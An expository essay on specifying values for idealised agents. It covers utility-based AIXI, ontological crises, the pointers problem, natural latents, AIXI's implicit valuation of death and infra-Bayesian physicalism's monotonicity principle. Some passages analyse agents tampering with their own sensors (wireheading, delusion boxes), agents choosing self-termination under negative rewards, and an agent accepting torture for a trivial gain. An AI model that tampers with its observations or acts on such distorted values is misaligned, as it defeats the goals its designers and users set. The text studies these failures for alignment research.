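If AIXI's main fault is that its reward arrives with the percept, the obvious remedy is to give it a utility function instead. Wyeth and Hutter rigorously define a utility-based AIXI that keeps the mixture of environments, but the environments only need to produce observations. A function u assigns a non-negative number to every history, including histories that stop after finitely many steps, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of u. An optimal policy exists if u satisfies their continuity condition.

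This is a considerable improvement for Alice. Her score ER depends on actions as well as observations, and its discounted sum meets the continuity condition, because months in the distant future contribute very little. A utility function can give a low value to histories in which the agent has tampered with its own sensors. It can even make some room for the bodyguard. Since u covers histories that stop, it can assign a high value to one that ends as the robot steps in front of a client who has a clear way out, and a low value to one that ends in front of a client who is cornered. (AIXI in its standard form in effect counts death as zero reward from then on.)

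But u is still a function of histories, and it has to be, because AIXI's environments only predict percepts. Two programs that simulate different worlds, one with animals in pain behind a wall and one without, count as the same environment if their predictions always agree. A utility function therefore has no hidden state to refer to, and it can take the animals into account only through an estimate, given the history, of how they are probably faring.

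Somebody has to estimate the child's health in advance, for every history the agent might encounter. The agent will correct its beliefs about what it will observe, but it will never correct this estimate, because the estimate is part of Alice's utility function and so part of what the agent wants. If whoever writes the function thinks that nets always work, the function may still award 0.95 for every donation in a region where the agent has observed plenty of evidence that the nets have holes, and the agent will keep donating there. A careful designer would anticipate the holes, but she would also have to anticipate every other way the estimate could be wrong.

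*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility on the agent's model of its environment instead. Such an agent learns what the world contains, finds the child in its model and values his health there, so a new discovery about nets changes its estimate but not its values. It gains nothing from a delusion box, because false images do not make the child in the model any healthier. But the agent needs an accurate model. If it mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. And it can value the child only as long as its model contains something it recognises as a child.

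## What becomes of values about the world when the agent's model of the world changes?

An agent that values the child in its model, and not just the pictures it receives, needs a model with children in it. But models change, as when physicists replaced solid atoms with nuclei and electrons, and later with quantum fields, or when people who grew up believing in souls stop believing in them. A utility function defined on the states of the old model has no values for the states of the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model contains. The agent can't plan towards its goal until it has worked out what the goal means in the new model.

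### Diamonds and souls

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an agent that has to make diamonds. The goal looks exact, because diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. In the example, programmers who know only the physics of 1900 build a version of AIXI whose every hypothesis is a world of classical atoms. Each atom has a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of its neighbours. The agent counts the carbon atoms with exactly four carbon neighbours in each possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected count.

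Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always had six protons in their nuclei. This agent can't, because none of its hypotheses contains protons. The simplest atomic world that fits the new results contains a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to increase the number of diamonds in the world outside that computer and assigns no value to the diamonds that people can hold in their hands.

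A more modern definition only postpones the problem. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, but protons consist of quarks, and physicists may find something more fundamental than quarks. Translating a goal into a new model also raises questions that the old vocabulary could not express. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. A goal from 1900 doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts, and anyone who decides is partly choosing what to value. *Diamond maximizer* compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who thought of persons as indivisible, and then learns that minds have parts, has to decide how much to care about a creature that has some of them, such as empathy and planning, but lacks recursive language.

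People adapt easily to some changes in their model of the world. Hardly anyone becomes less loyal to a friend on learning that he consists of cells, or that cells consist of atoms. Losing a belief in souls is harder. Suppose Clara nurses her dying father because she cares about his soul, by which she means something that gives him his character, feels what he feels and will outlive his body. Then she comes to doubt that souls exist. She might decide that she had really cared about his character and feelings, which are still there, or that what she cared about does not exist and one of her reasons for nursing him has gone. Her earlier values don't settle the matter, because in her old model character, feeling and survival all belonged to one thing, and she never had to decide which of them was important.

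### Matching a description to a learned model

A designer who expects an agent to learn its own model can't refer in advance to the parts of that model. Bill Hibbard's solution, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to give the agent a description and let it look for a match. Given its history h, the agent chooses the program q₀ that maximises P(h | q)·ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the prior probability of program q and is higher for shorter programs. It then searches q₀ for whatever fits a description such as "John Smith is healthy", which may come with an address, photographs or recordings. The program has hidden internal states, so the utility of a history is an average over the sequences z of hidden states that may have accompanied it:

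u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z), summed over z

This resembles the score with which Alice judged her donations, except that the probabilities come from the learned model.

In Hibbard's first example, the agent observes two of a world's three on/off variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". Its observations usually follow a seven-step cycle, which two on/off variables cannot produce by themselves, so the agent has to infer a third. Its model then contains exactly one variable that fits the description. The agent can overwrite its own observations but does not, because each step has a 1 per cent chance of disrupting the cycle, and an agent that could not see the disruption would guess the hidden variable less accurately. In a fully predictable world, the agent would lose this reason to keep observing once it had learned the rules.

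The description itself assumes something about the world. If the learned model turned out to have no unobserved variable, or two, Hibbard's phrase would match no variable or more than one, and the agent would fail or have to keep searching. Hibbard accepts that his method cannot work for an agent whose designer knows nothing about its environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write flexible descriptions. That seems reasonable for John Smith, who will look like his photograph under any theory of physics, but less so for suffering, which cannot be photographed, and it does not help Clara.

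The match can also change as the agent learns. In Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent applies its utility function to the entire history at every time step, because the model depends on all of it. A new observation can therefore change the value of long-past events, much as Clara's doubts change what she thinks she was doing at her father's bedside.

### Translating the old model into the new one

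De Blanc considers an agent that has both an old and a new model of the world and must translate its utility function from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states and specifies the probability of moving between any two states under each action, as well as the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same actions and observations. The agent needs a mapping φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the expected utility of the old states under that distribution.

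To find φ, the agent also looks for a mapping in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. It chooses the pair so that either model can stand in for the other as well as possible:

- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of the action there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts directly.
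- φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ, which is the same test in the other direction.
- A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀, so that corresponding states produce similar observations.

Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. The agent adds up the divergences for all states and actions and adjusts the mappings step by step until the total stops falling.

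In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
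| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The fifth square gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as hoped. The fit is imperfect because a model with four squares cannot fully reproduce one with five. An agent that steps right from the middle square is certain to arrive at square 4, but a prediction made through the old model gives that result a probability of only 36 per cent and gives the right end 50 per cent.

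The example works because the agent's goal was something it could observe. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square. In the new one they are different squares, and the method chooses the right end because the observation there is the same as before. De Blanc finds this the most plausible answer, but allows that a weak case could be made for square 4. The method would have given the wrong goal to an agent that cared about its distance from the left end. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old square 2, the method would have valued the new middle square at about 0.5, although nothing in the agent's old values implied that the middle was half as good.

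Symmetry can make the choice of mapping arbitrary. Suppose an agent lives in a ring of four identical-looking rooms, can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and wants to be in the room where it began. Suppose also that its new model is an exact copy of the old one. A mapping that rotates the ring by one, two or three rooms predicts every move and observation perfectly, and so does the mapping that leaves each room in place. De Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference, so the four mappings tie, and three of them send the agent to the wrong room. Even in the corridor, runs from different random starting points ended in several different mappings. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too demanding for large models, and he aimed to introduce the problem rather than settle it.

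### Ghosts

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes the same difficulty when one agent tries to help another. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. For example, people infer trees, friends and the happiness of strangers from the light that reaches their eyes.

Suppose an AI system shows a woman pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as high as the others. When a picture includes a news report of mass graves, she ranks that world low. The system may conclude that she minds genocide only when it is reported. It should obviously have attended to the killings themselves, not to her estimate of them. But if she also cares whether ghosts are happy, and ghosts don't exist,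 there is nothing in the world for the system to attend to.

If the system uses a person's model of the world, it inherits her mistakes. If it uses its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables she cares about. Asking her to rank actions instead of worlds does not help, because she would have to predict the effects of those actions with her own model, and a medieval farmer's model does not include genetic engineering. Her behaviour is not enough to infer her values either, since she may care about people whom none of her choices will ever affect.

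Wentworth concludes that the hard part is pointing, not valuing. He asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's head, and what "correspond" means. Clara's case suggests that pointing and valuing are difficult to separate. Whether her father's character is an acceptable replacement for his soul depends on what she cared about in the soul, so she can't settle the question with a method that measures only how well two models fit together.

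### Testable consequences or a permanent vocabulary

One response is to define value by what tests would reveal, as Kosoy's instrumental rewards do. Actions and observations stay the same when theories change, so an agent that wants as much as possible of whatever scratches sapphire, conducts heat better than copper and bends light as strongly as diamond does can keep that goal however much physics changes. But values defined this way cannot cover anything the tests can't detect, such as animals on a spacecraft that is out of contact, or a soul that makes no observable difference. They also depend on which tests someone chooses. A test for radioactivity would exclude diamond made of carbon-14, while a test for hardness would not. De Blanc rejects the extreme version, in which a goal refers only to the agent's own percepts, because percepts are a proxy for the changes in the world that the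 agent's builders want.

Another response is to choose one permanent vocabulary and require every theory to come with a translation into it. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy sketches an agent with an "ontological model" that never changes and a reward r defined on its states. Each hypothesis about the world comes with a mapping ι from its own states to those of the ontological model, so the reward for a state s is r(ι(s)). Unlike de Blanc's φ, this mapping has to preserve the transitions exactly. It also has to match the starting states, which would settle the case of the four rooms. The agent never has to translate its values partway through its life, because every hypothesis it can come to believe already has a translation.

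For this to work, the ontological model has to leave much open. Kosoy lets it specify sets of permitted probabilities instead of exact ones. Clara's model might include her father, who is either in pain or not, and put almost no limits on what causes pain. Either a theory of humours or a theory of nerves could then fill in the details. But the agent cannot believe a theory that has no translation. If every state described in Clara's permanent vocabulary included a soul, she would have to find souls in every possible world, just as the diamond agent had to find classical atoms. A sparser vocabulary reduces this danger, and infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a very sparse one. Under that theory, a person's values have to be restated in terms of computations, and Kosoy is unsure whether it is reasonable to apply the theory to humans.

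### Concepts that different learners share

Both of these responses restrict what an agent may value or believe. A third approach is to let agents learn any model and look for concepts that will appear in all of them. For example, anyone who studies trees will find that examining one tree gives information about others, and an alien with a very different mind could discover the same pattern.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this idea into a theorem. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain how the parts are related. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

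- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

If X₁ is the first 500 rolls of a loaded die and X₂ is the next 500, either batch gives a good estimate of the die's bias, and one batch doesn't help predict the other for someone who already knows the bias. The bias is therefore approximately natural. So is the temperature of a gas, which an observer can work out from any of several well-separated regions.

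If the first agent's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable the second agent uses, provided that the second one also mediates, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given it. The second agent's variable then determines everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including the first agent's variable, which can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. This is guaranteed only for natural latents. The second agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, because each trivially mediates. For the first agent's variable to be a function of the second's in every case, it must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

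The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the majority in the first is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

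An agent that values a natural latent can therefore adopt a new theory without guessing at a translation, as long as the new theory makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and explains the connection between them. Two natural latents over the same parts also determine each other, so the agent does not have to choose between them. But many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose Nora's dog is in pain on half of all days. On days with pain, he has an 80 per cent chance of limping in the morning and, independently, the same chance in the evening. On days without pain, each chance is 20 per cent. One observation still leaves 0.72 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the pain, so the pain is far from redundant. If there were 25 independent, equally reliable signs in the morning and another 25 in the evening, the majority of either set would be wrong less than once in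 a thousand days, and the pain would be very nearly a natural latent. The theorem is therefore most useful for values about things that leave many traces, and suffering that nobody will ever see leaves the fewest. Two agents might still share a concept of pain learned from animals they could watch, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will apply it in the same way to an animal they cannot watch.

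Part of Clara's concept of the soul carries over to a new model of the world. Her father's conduct last year and his conduct this year reveal much the same character, and any theory that explains the connection between them has to contain something equivalent to that character. His survival after death leaves no such evidence, so a new theory may not have a counterpart for it.

Under a looser definition of natural latents, neither part of the world has to determine the latent variable completely. For example, a cold room may fog a mirror and give somebody goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperatures, then once she has seen the mirror she learns nothing more about the temperature from her skin, though she still does not know it exactly. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that wherever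 a looser latent exists, a strict one does too. One step was invalid, and a new, computer-checked proof followed a year later. In the example, the strict latent is only whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror, so somebody who cared about the exact temperature would end up with a coarser value than she started with.

It is less clear how far this applies to the things people care about most. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the standard examples for being gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. In his 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a foothold. They identify which information a concept has to carry, but give much less guidance on how a mind should represent it or on the laws that connect one concept to another. A commenter on that update doubts that love and humour would be natural concepts for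 a mind built differently from a human one. This seems too pessimistic about the concepts, since an alien that never laughed would still need a notion of what people find funny to predict them. The commenter also objects that how people extend their values to new cases may depend on how human minds work. This is harder to answer, because an alien could have the concept and extend it differently.

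Honesty may be an example. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* points out that someone who puts out poisoned bait deceives the ants, which carry it home as food, yet few people would call her dishonest. Perhaps that is because people do not regard ants as partners in communication. A much more intelligent agent could agree with humans about every fact concerning ants, bait and belief, and still have to decide whether to regard humans as partners in communication.

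## Can an agent hold that something should not exist at all?

A breeder learns that two of her dogs carry the same rare gene. Any puppies they had together would be in severe pain from birth and die within weeks. She keeps the dogs apart because she thinks it better that such puppies never exist. To represent her view, a model has to rank a world with these puppies below a world with no puppies. It is not enough for the model to represent suffering that nobody sees, or to identify suffering under a new theory of physics.

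Most people would agree that it is wrong to create a life that would be miserable. Many also hold that nobody has a duty to create a life just because it would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of views the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson defended a version in the 1960s, and Jeff McMahan later named it. Few people dispute the first view, but the second is controversial.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can represent the view that something should not exist at all. "No puppies" is one more outcome, and a utility function can place it above "puppies in constant pain". This is harder in frameworks that put further restrictions on the value of nonexistence. AIXI gives the end of its own existence a fixed value of zero, and infra-Bayesian physicalism does not allow the world to get worse when more things exist.

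### What the end is worth to AIXI

AIXI's mixture of environments includes programs that at some point stop producing output. No algorithm can filter them all out, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If it gives one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other possible percept 0.3, 0.2 is missing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. An agent that receives no percept has nothing to respond to, so it never acts again.

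"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying (receiving no more percepts) is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Neither missing percepts nor percepts with a reward of 0 add anything to the expected sum of rewards. The designer never chose to value death at 0, but this value can determine whether the agent prefers to go on existing.

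Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.2 a day for as long as it exists, with a discount factor of 0.9, and can end its existence at any time. Continuing is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 and ending is worth 0, so it continues. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, continuing is worth −0.8/(1 − 0.9) = −8. Ending is still worth 0, because no rewards follow it, so the agent ends its existence at once. If the interaction could never end, the same subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 10 and leave their ranking unchanged.

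Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero. They also prove that if the rewards are always negative, the same agent will take an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available. They suggest that designers might use negative rewards to make a dangerously capable system shut itself down, but add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

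AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely, one with a 10 per cent chance of death each day and one that is safe but otherwise identical. After surviving for 50 days, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of only about 0.5 per cent, even if that is the one it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that, as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance that its current course of action will kill it goes to zero. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

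Martin and colleagues open their paper with David Hume's remark that misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation". AIXI can represent such a life if its designer allows rewards lower than the one assigned to death. Death has an implicit reward of zero, so a reward range of −1 to 1 would be enough. The designer could also add an explicit death state and choose its reward.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability means death. A program may stop producing output because it has no prediction, in which case the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next. They consider an agent that responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever, so the two interpretations agree. Otherwise they can conflict. In one example, action 1 safely gives a reward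 of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

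The conflict is sharper when rewards range from −1 to 0. Death is then the best possible outcome on one interpretation, and as bad as a reward of −1 forever on the worst-case interpretation. An agent that assumes the worst values the end of a life no more highly than the worst life that could have followed, so it cannot rate any life as worse than its end. One advantage of the worst-case interpretation is that a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below arbitrarily closely, which is not generally possible if silence means death and rewards can be negative.

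### Caring about what the universe computes

AIXI's zero concerns only the agent's own end, while the breeder is thinking about the puppies. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021, suits values like hers better in one respect, because it lets an agent care directly about what exists. It combines worst-case planning with values about computations.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of probability distributions where an ordinary Bayesian agent has one. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over that set. In a 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (episode 14), Kosoy discussed an agent that sees a 0 or a 1 each day. On even days the digits follow a pattern the agent could learn, but on odd days they behave in a way none of its hypotheses predicts. An ordinary Bayesian agent may then fail to learn even the pattern, because the failures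 on odd days distort its beliefs about even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can have definite beliefs about even days and allow anything on odd ones. If the truth lies in its set, it can expect to do at least as well as its worst case.

The theory is physicalist because it describes the universe from the outside and treats the agent as one of the programs the universe may be running. Each hypothesis describes both the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs, and can link them. For instance, when somebody runs a program on a computer, the number on the screen should match the program's output.

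These links determine which programs the universe runs. Take a program that outputs either 0 or 1. If the physical world would look the same either way, there is no reason to think that the universe runs the program. If the world would look completely different, the universe certainly runs it. Now suppose the agent has no idea what the output is, and the output affects only a lamp, which is lit with a probability of 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The universe then runs the program with a probability of at least 0.6, the difference between the two. An operation called the bridge transform does this calculation for all programs at once. The programs do not have to run on a computer; for example, the universe computes 7 × 9 whenever somebody sets out seven rows of nine eggs.

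The agent tries to minimise a loss (a utility with the sign reversed) that depends only on which programs run and what they output. On this theory, a dog in pain is a computation that the universe runs in the dog's nervous system. The agent can assign a loss to that computation even if it never observes the dog. Animals on a spacecraft that is permanently out of radio contact count as much as animals in the next room, provided the agent's beliefs about physics imply that they are still there. Kosoy's earlier instrumental rewards could not represent this.

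The agent also doesn't need to translate its values when physicists replace atoms with quantum fields, because every theory of physics comes with an account of which programs run. Someone must still supply the program that defines a dog in pain. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people's values rely on an implicit theory of people, which could serve here as a theory of chemistry does in defining diamonds. They leave open what to do if the theory behind such a definition is probabilistic.

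The focus on computation also rules out valuing a real thing over a perfect simulation of it, because an agent that cares only about computations has to treat the two as equal. Filan asked Kosoy to compare a quantum universe that contains a simulated classical world with a classical universe that contains a simulated quantum world. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function could not really distinguish between them. This theory cannot represent the preference of people who would refuse Nozick's experience machine because the mountains in it are not real.

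### Identical minds

The theory does not count copies either. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine two servers in separate rooms, both running the same AI program. There seem to be two copies, even if the servers are moved into one room. But suppose a single computer replaces them and performs every step twice to catch errors. Then it is unclear whether there are two copies or one, and the same is true of a computer with thicker wires. Kosoy concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies, only whether the universe runs a program, perhaps with some probability.

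An agent of this kind cannot hold that two identical torments are worse than one. This makes little difference to dogs or people. No two have exactly the same bodies, surroundings and memories, so their experiences are different computations. It matters more for simulated minds, which somebody could run repeatedly in exactly the same way.

Kosoy's view is persuasive for the computer that checks its work, since it would be strange if error correction doubled a simulated person's suffering. It is less persuasive for two people who suffer in exactly the same way in identical cells on different continents. Most people would say that there are two victims and that rescuing one reduces the total suffering. On Kosoy's view, the rescue adds the computation of a freed prisoner but does not reduce the suffering, because the universe still runs the same computation in the other cell.

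Copies of an agent can also have different experiences. Kosoy and Appel's original loss function for a selfish agent depends only on the copy that is best off, so if one copy is in bliss and another in agony, the agent counts itself as blissful. They describe this loss function as somewhat arbitrary, but every loss function in the original theory must satisfy a further constraint, which excludes the breeder's view.

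### Why more computation is never worse

Any description of the universe may be incomplete, and a finer one may reveal computations that a coarser one missed. Kosoy and Appel wanted a finer description to narrow the agent's uncertainty, never to reveal something the agent had already ruled out. They therefore designed the bridge transform so that it can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. The agent's beliefs allow every set of programs that includes the ones physics requires. Kosoy told Filan that, as far as the agent knows, structures below the level of quantum fields might encode "lots of suffering humans".

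Planning for the worst case turns this open-mindedness into a restriction on values. Let S be the set of programs that physics requires to run, and let L(T) be the loss when the programs in T run. (To keep things simple, treat the outputs of the programs as fixed.) The agent judges S by the worst loss that any larger set could bring:

L*(S) = max L(T), over all sets T that contain S

When S grows, fewer sets contain it, so the maximum falls or stays the same. Whatever loss function L the agent starts with, it acts on L*, which never rises when more programs run, a property called the monotonicity principle. If the agent wishes that a certain program did not run, the wish has no effect on its choices, because in the worst case the program is already running.

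Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that has no memory and cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Let R be the program "the agent decides what to do after seeing a red room", and let G be the same for green. The universe runs R if it would look different depending on, say, whether the agent would raise its left or its right hand on seeing a red room. Ignoring any links between the two programs, there are four possibilities: neither runs, only R runs, only G runs, or both run. The principle requires four inequalities:

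- L(neither) ≥ L(R)
- L(neither) ≥ L(G)
- L(R) ≥ L(both)
- L(G) ≥ L(both)

The agent must value every possibility at least as much as seeing nothing and no more than seeing both rooms, but it can prefer one colour to the other by any margin.

Suppose the red room is agony, worse than nothing. Then L(R) is greater than L(neither), which violates the first inequality. To see what the agent would do, suppose the losses are 0 for neither room, 10 for the red room and −5 for the pleasant green room, and that the loss for both rooms is the sum of the red and green losses.

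| Programs that physics requires | Intended loss, L | Loss the agent acts on, L* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 |
| R only | 10 | 10 |
| G only | −5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Suppose somebody offers the agent both rooms when it would otherwise see neither. It should refuse under the intended losses, because its loss would rise from 0 to 5. But it acts on L*, which falls from 10 to 5, so it accepts. It is also indifferent between the red room and nothing, and would enter the red room for any additional benefit.

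The principle also rules out the other half of the procreation asymmetry for any agent that prefers a happy life to a miserable one. If the green room is better than the red, then L(neither) ≥ L(R) > L(G), so the green room must also be better than neither room. Such an agent must therefore count a happy life as better than no life.

An agent that followed the principle could prefer a healthy litter to a sick one, but it could never prefer having no litter to having a sick one. If it cared only about itself, death would be the worst possible outcome. If it cared about the whole world, nothing could be worse than the destruction of everything, and it could never object to the creation of an entirely separate world, however terrible.

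### Can people accept the principle?

Kosoy told Filan that the principle was "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. She has also called its apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. When a reader asked how the theory could model people, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than the destruction of the universe, her short answer was that she did not know.

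Kosoy and Appel consider several explanations and find it most plausible that people are not perfect physicalists. Nothing in human evolution required people to see their own minds as ordinary parts of the universe, and it took them many centuries to begin to do so. Their values might therefore depend on their own points of view in a way that a neutral list of computations cannot capture. Kosoy later sketched an AI system that would give its user's point of view this special status. Its losses would depend on the user's actions and observations and would not have to obey the principle. The system could then represent the user's view that a life of agony would be worse for her than death. But to represent her concern for animals she never sees, it would again need hidden rewards like Alice's.

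Another explanation turns the preference into a belief. An agent has never died, so it should not be certain that death is the end. If it assigns some probability to an afterlife, death is no longer the worst case, and someone who prefers death to agony might just be optimistic about what comes next. Kosoy and Appel suggest that similar reasoning applies to agents that care about others. This redescription does not fit the breeder. She does not believe that puppies who are never born go somewhere pleasant, and proof that they go nowhere would not change her mind.

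People could also accept the principle and conclude that their preferences are mistaken. One argument for this is that evolution made pain intense so that animals would avoid injury, and that pain can make death attractive only as a side effect. This may well be true, but evolution also explains why parents love their children, and few parents would see that as a reason to stop loving them. The breeder could likewise accept the explanation and still refuse to produce the litter.

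Kosoy and Appel argue that the principle might do little damage in practice. Suppose an AI system learned its user's loss function and then followed the principle. It would choose wrongly if its only options were the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but by then something would already have gone badly wrong. It might also choose wrongly if it created several separate worlds and some of them were terrible, but it would usually have no incentive to do this.

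This is too optimistic, because people mostly create suffering as a by-product of something else. A farmer keeps hens in cramped cages because the eggs are cheaper to produce. An agent that followed the principle could prefer contented hens to miserable ones. But if contented hens cost too much, it would not object to the cages for the hens' sake, because it could not think that a miserable hen was worse than no hen.

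### Torture for an ice cream

One critic of the theory argues that the problem comes from worst-case planning itself. The critic imagines an agent that can create a new person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it assumes that every quark is full of tiny copies of this torture. If one more copy makes hardly any difference, the new torture adds almost nothing bad by the agent's reckoning. The worst case does not contain hidden copies of the child eating her ice cream, because those would be good. The ice cream therefore keeps its full value, and the agent accepts the deal.

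The argument assumes that each additional copy of a torment adds less to the total badness than the one before. Suppose the badness of n identical torments, measured in ice creams, is a million times √n. The first torment is then as bad as losing a million ice creams. But if n copies already exist, one more adds only about 500,000/√n, which is less than one ice cream once n exceeds 250 billion. If the badness were proportional to n, every additional torment would be as bad as losing a million ice creams, and the agent would refuse. Using this alternative would require substantial changes to Kosoy and Appel's theory, because the theory does not represent the number of copies.

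An agent with ordinary probabilities could accept the assumption about copies and still refuse the deal. In a very large universe, it might expect many hidden copies of the torture but would have no reason to expect fewer copies of the ice cream. If the value of ice creams also grew with the square root of their number, both effects would shrink by the same factor, and the torture would still matter a million times as much. The infra-Bayesian agent accepts the deal because it expects hidden copies only of what it dislikes.

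Kosoy replies that worst-case planning leads to this result only if the agent also allows for the possibility that anything at all is running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does allow for this, because it gives the theory convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectures that these properties are important for learning, but does not know whether they are necessary. Her reply defends worst-case planning in general, since an agent with narrower beliefs could rule out torture inside quarks. The objection still applies to infra-Bayesian physicalism, and a conjecture about learning is a weak reason to accept the result.

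Worst-case planning also makes less sense in places that are already terrible. Pessimism about unknown changes is usually justified, because most random changes to a human body or a city would do harm. But a meteorite shower might improve a minefield by setting off some of the mines, and random sabotage would probably improve a place designed to cause as much suffering as possible. One proposed remedy is for the agent to assume that unknown forces push the world towards complete disorder rather than the worst possible state. The proposal does not cover how this would affect the theory's proofs.

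### The conservative repair

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Ogren presents a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, using mathematics that Kosoy devised. The original bridge transform, which Ogren calls liberal, allows any program to be running. Ogren's version replaces it with a conservative transform, which assumes that a program does not run unless the agent's beliefs about physics give a reason why it must.

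Ogren constructs it by starting with everything the liberal transform allows and discarding the possibilities in which the universe runs more than it has to. Ogren then adds whatever the agent needs to avoid claiming knowledge that nothing in the universe could support. If nobody has ever multiplied 7 by 9, and nothing else in the universe depends on the answer, the agent's beliefs have to allow answers other than 63. Finally, Ogren adds mixtures of the remaining possibilities, so the result is again a suitable set of beliefs.

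If physics requires only the green-room program to run, the agent no longer has to assume that the red-room program is running too. It can act on the intended loss of −5, and it will refuse the offer of both rooms because accepting would raise its loss from 0 to 5. The agent can also hold the breeder's ranking, because it can believe that keeping the dogs apart prevents the suffering. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

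In return, the theory loses a property of the liberal transform. Narrowing one's beliefs should only remove possibilities, but under the conservative transform it can add them. Ogren's example has one physical state and two possible answers to every question about computation, which amounts to a single program that outputs either 1 or 2.

| The agent's belief about the output | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
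|---|---|---|
| It may be 1 or 2 | The program may or may not run | The program does not run |
| It is 1 | The program runs | The program runs |

While both outputs are possible, the physical state is the same for each, so nothing seems to depend on the program, and under the conservative transform it does not run. Once the agent is certain that the output is 1, no other output is left to compare it with. The output then counts as a fact that the physical world settles, which is what it means for the program to run.

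Suppose this program is a simulation of someone in torment, with a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it does not. The worst-case loss is 0 under the broad belief and 10 under the narrow one. But the narrow belief is a special case of the broad one, so its worst-case loss should be no higher. The liberal transform avoids this inconsistency by assigning both beliefs a worst-case loss of 10, but then the agent can never believe that the torment is absent.

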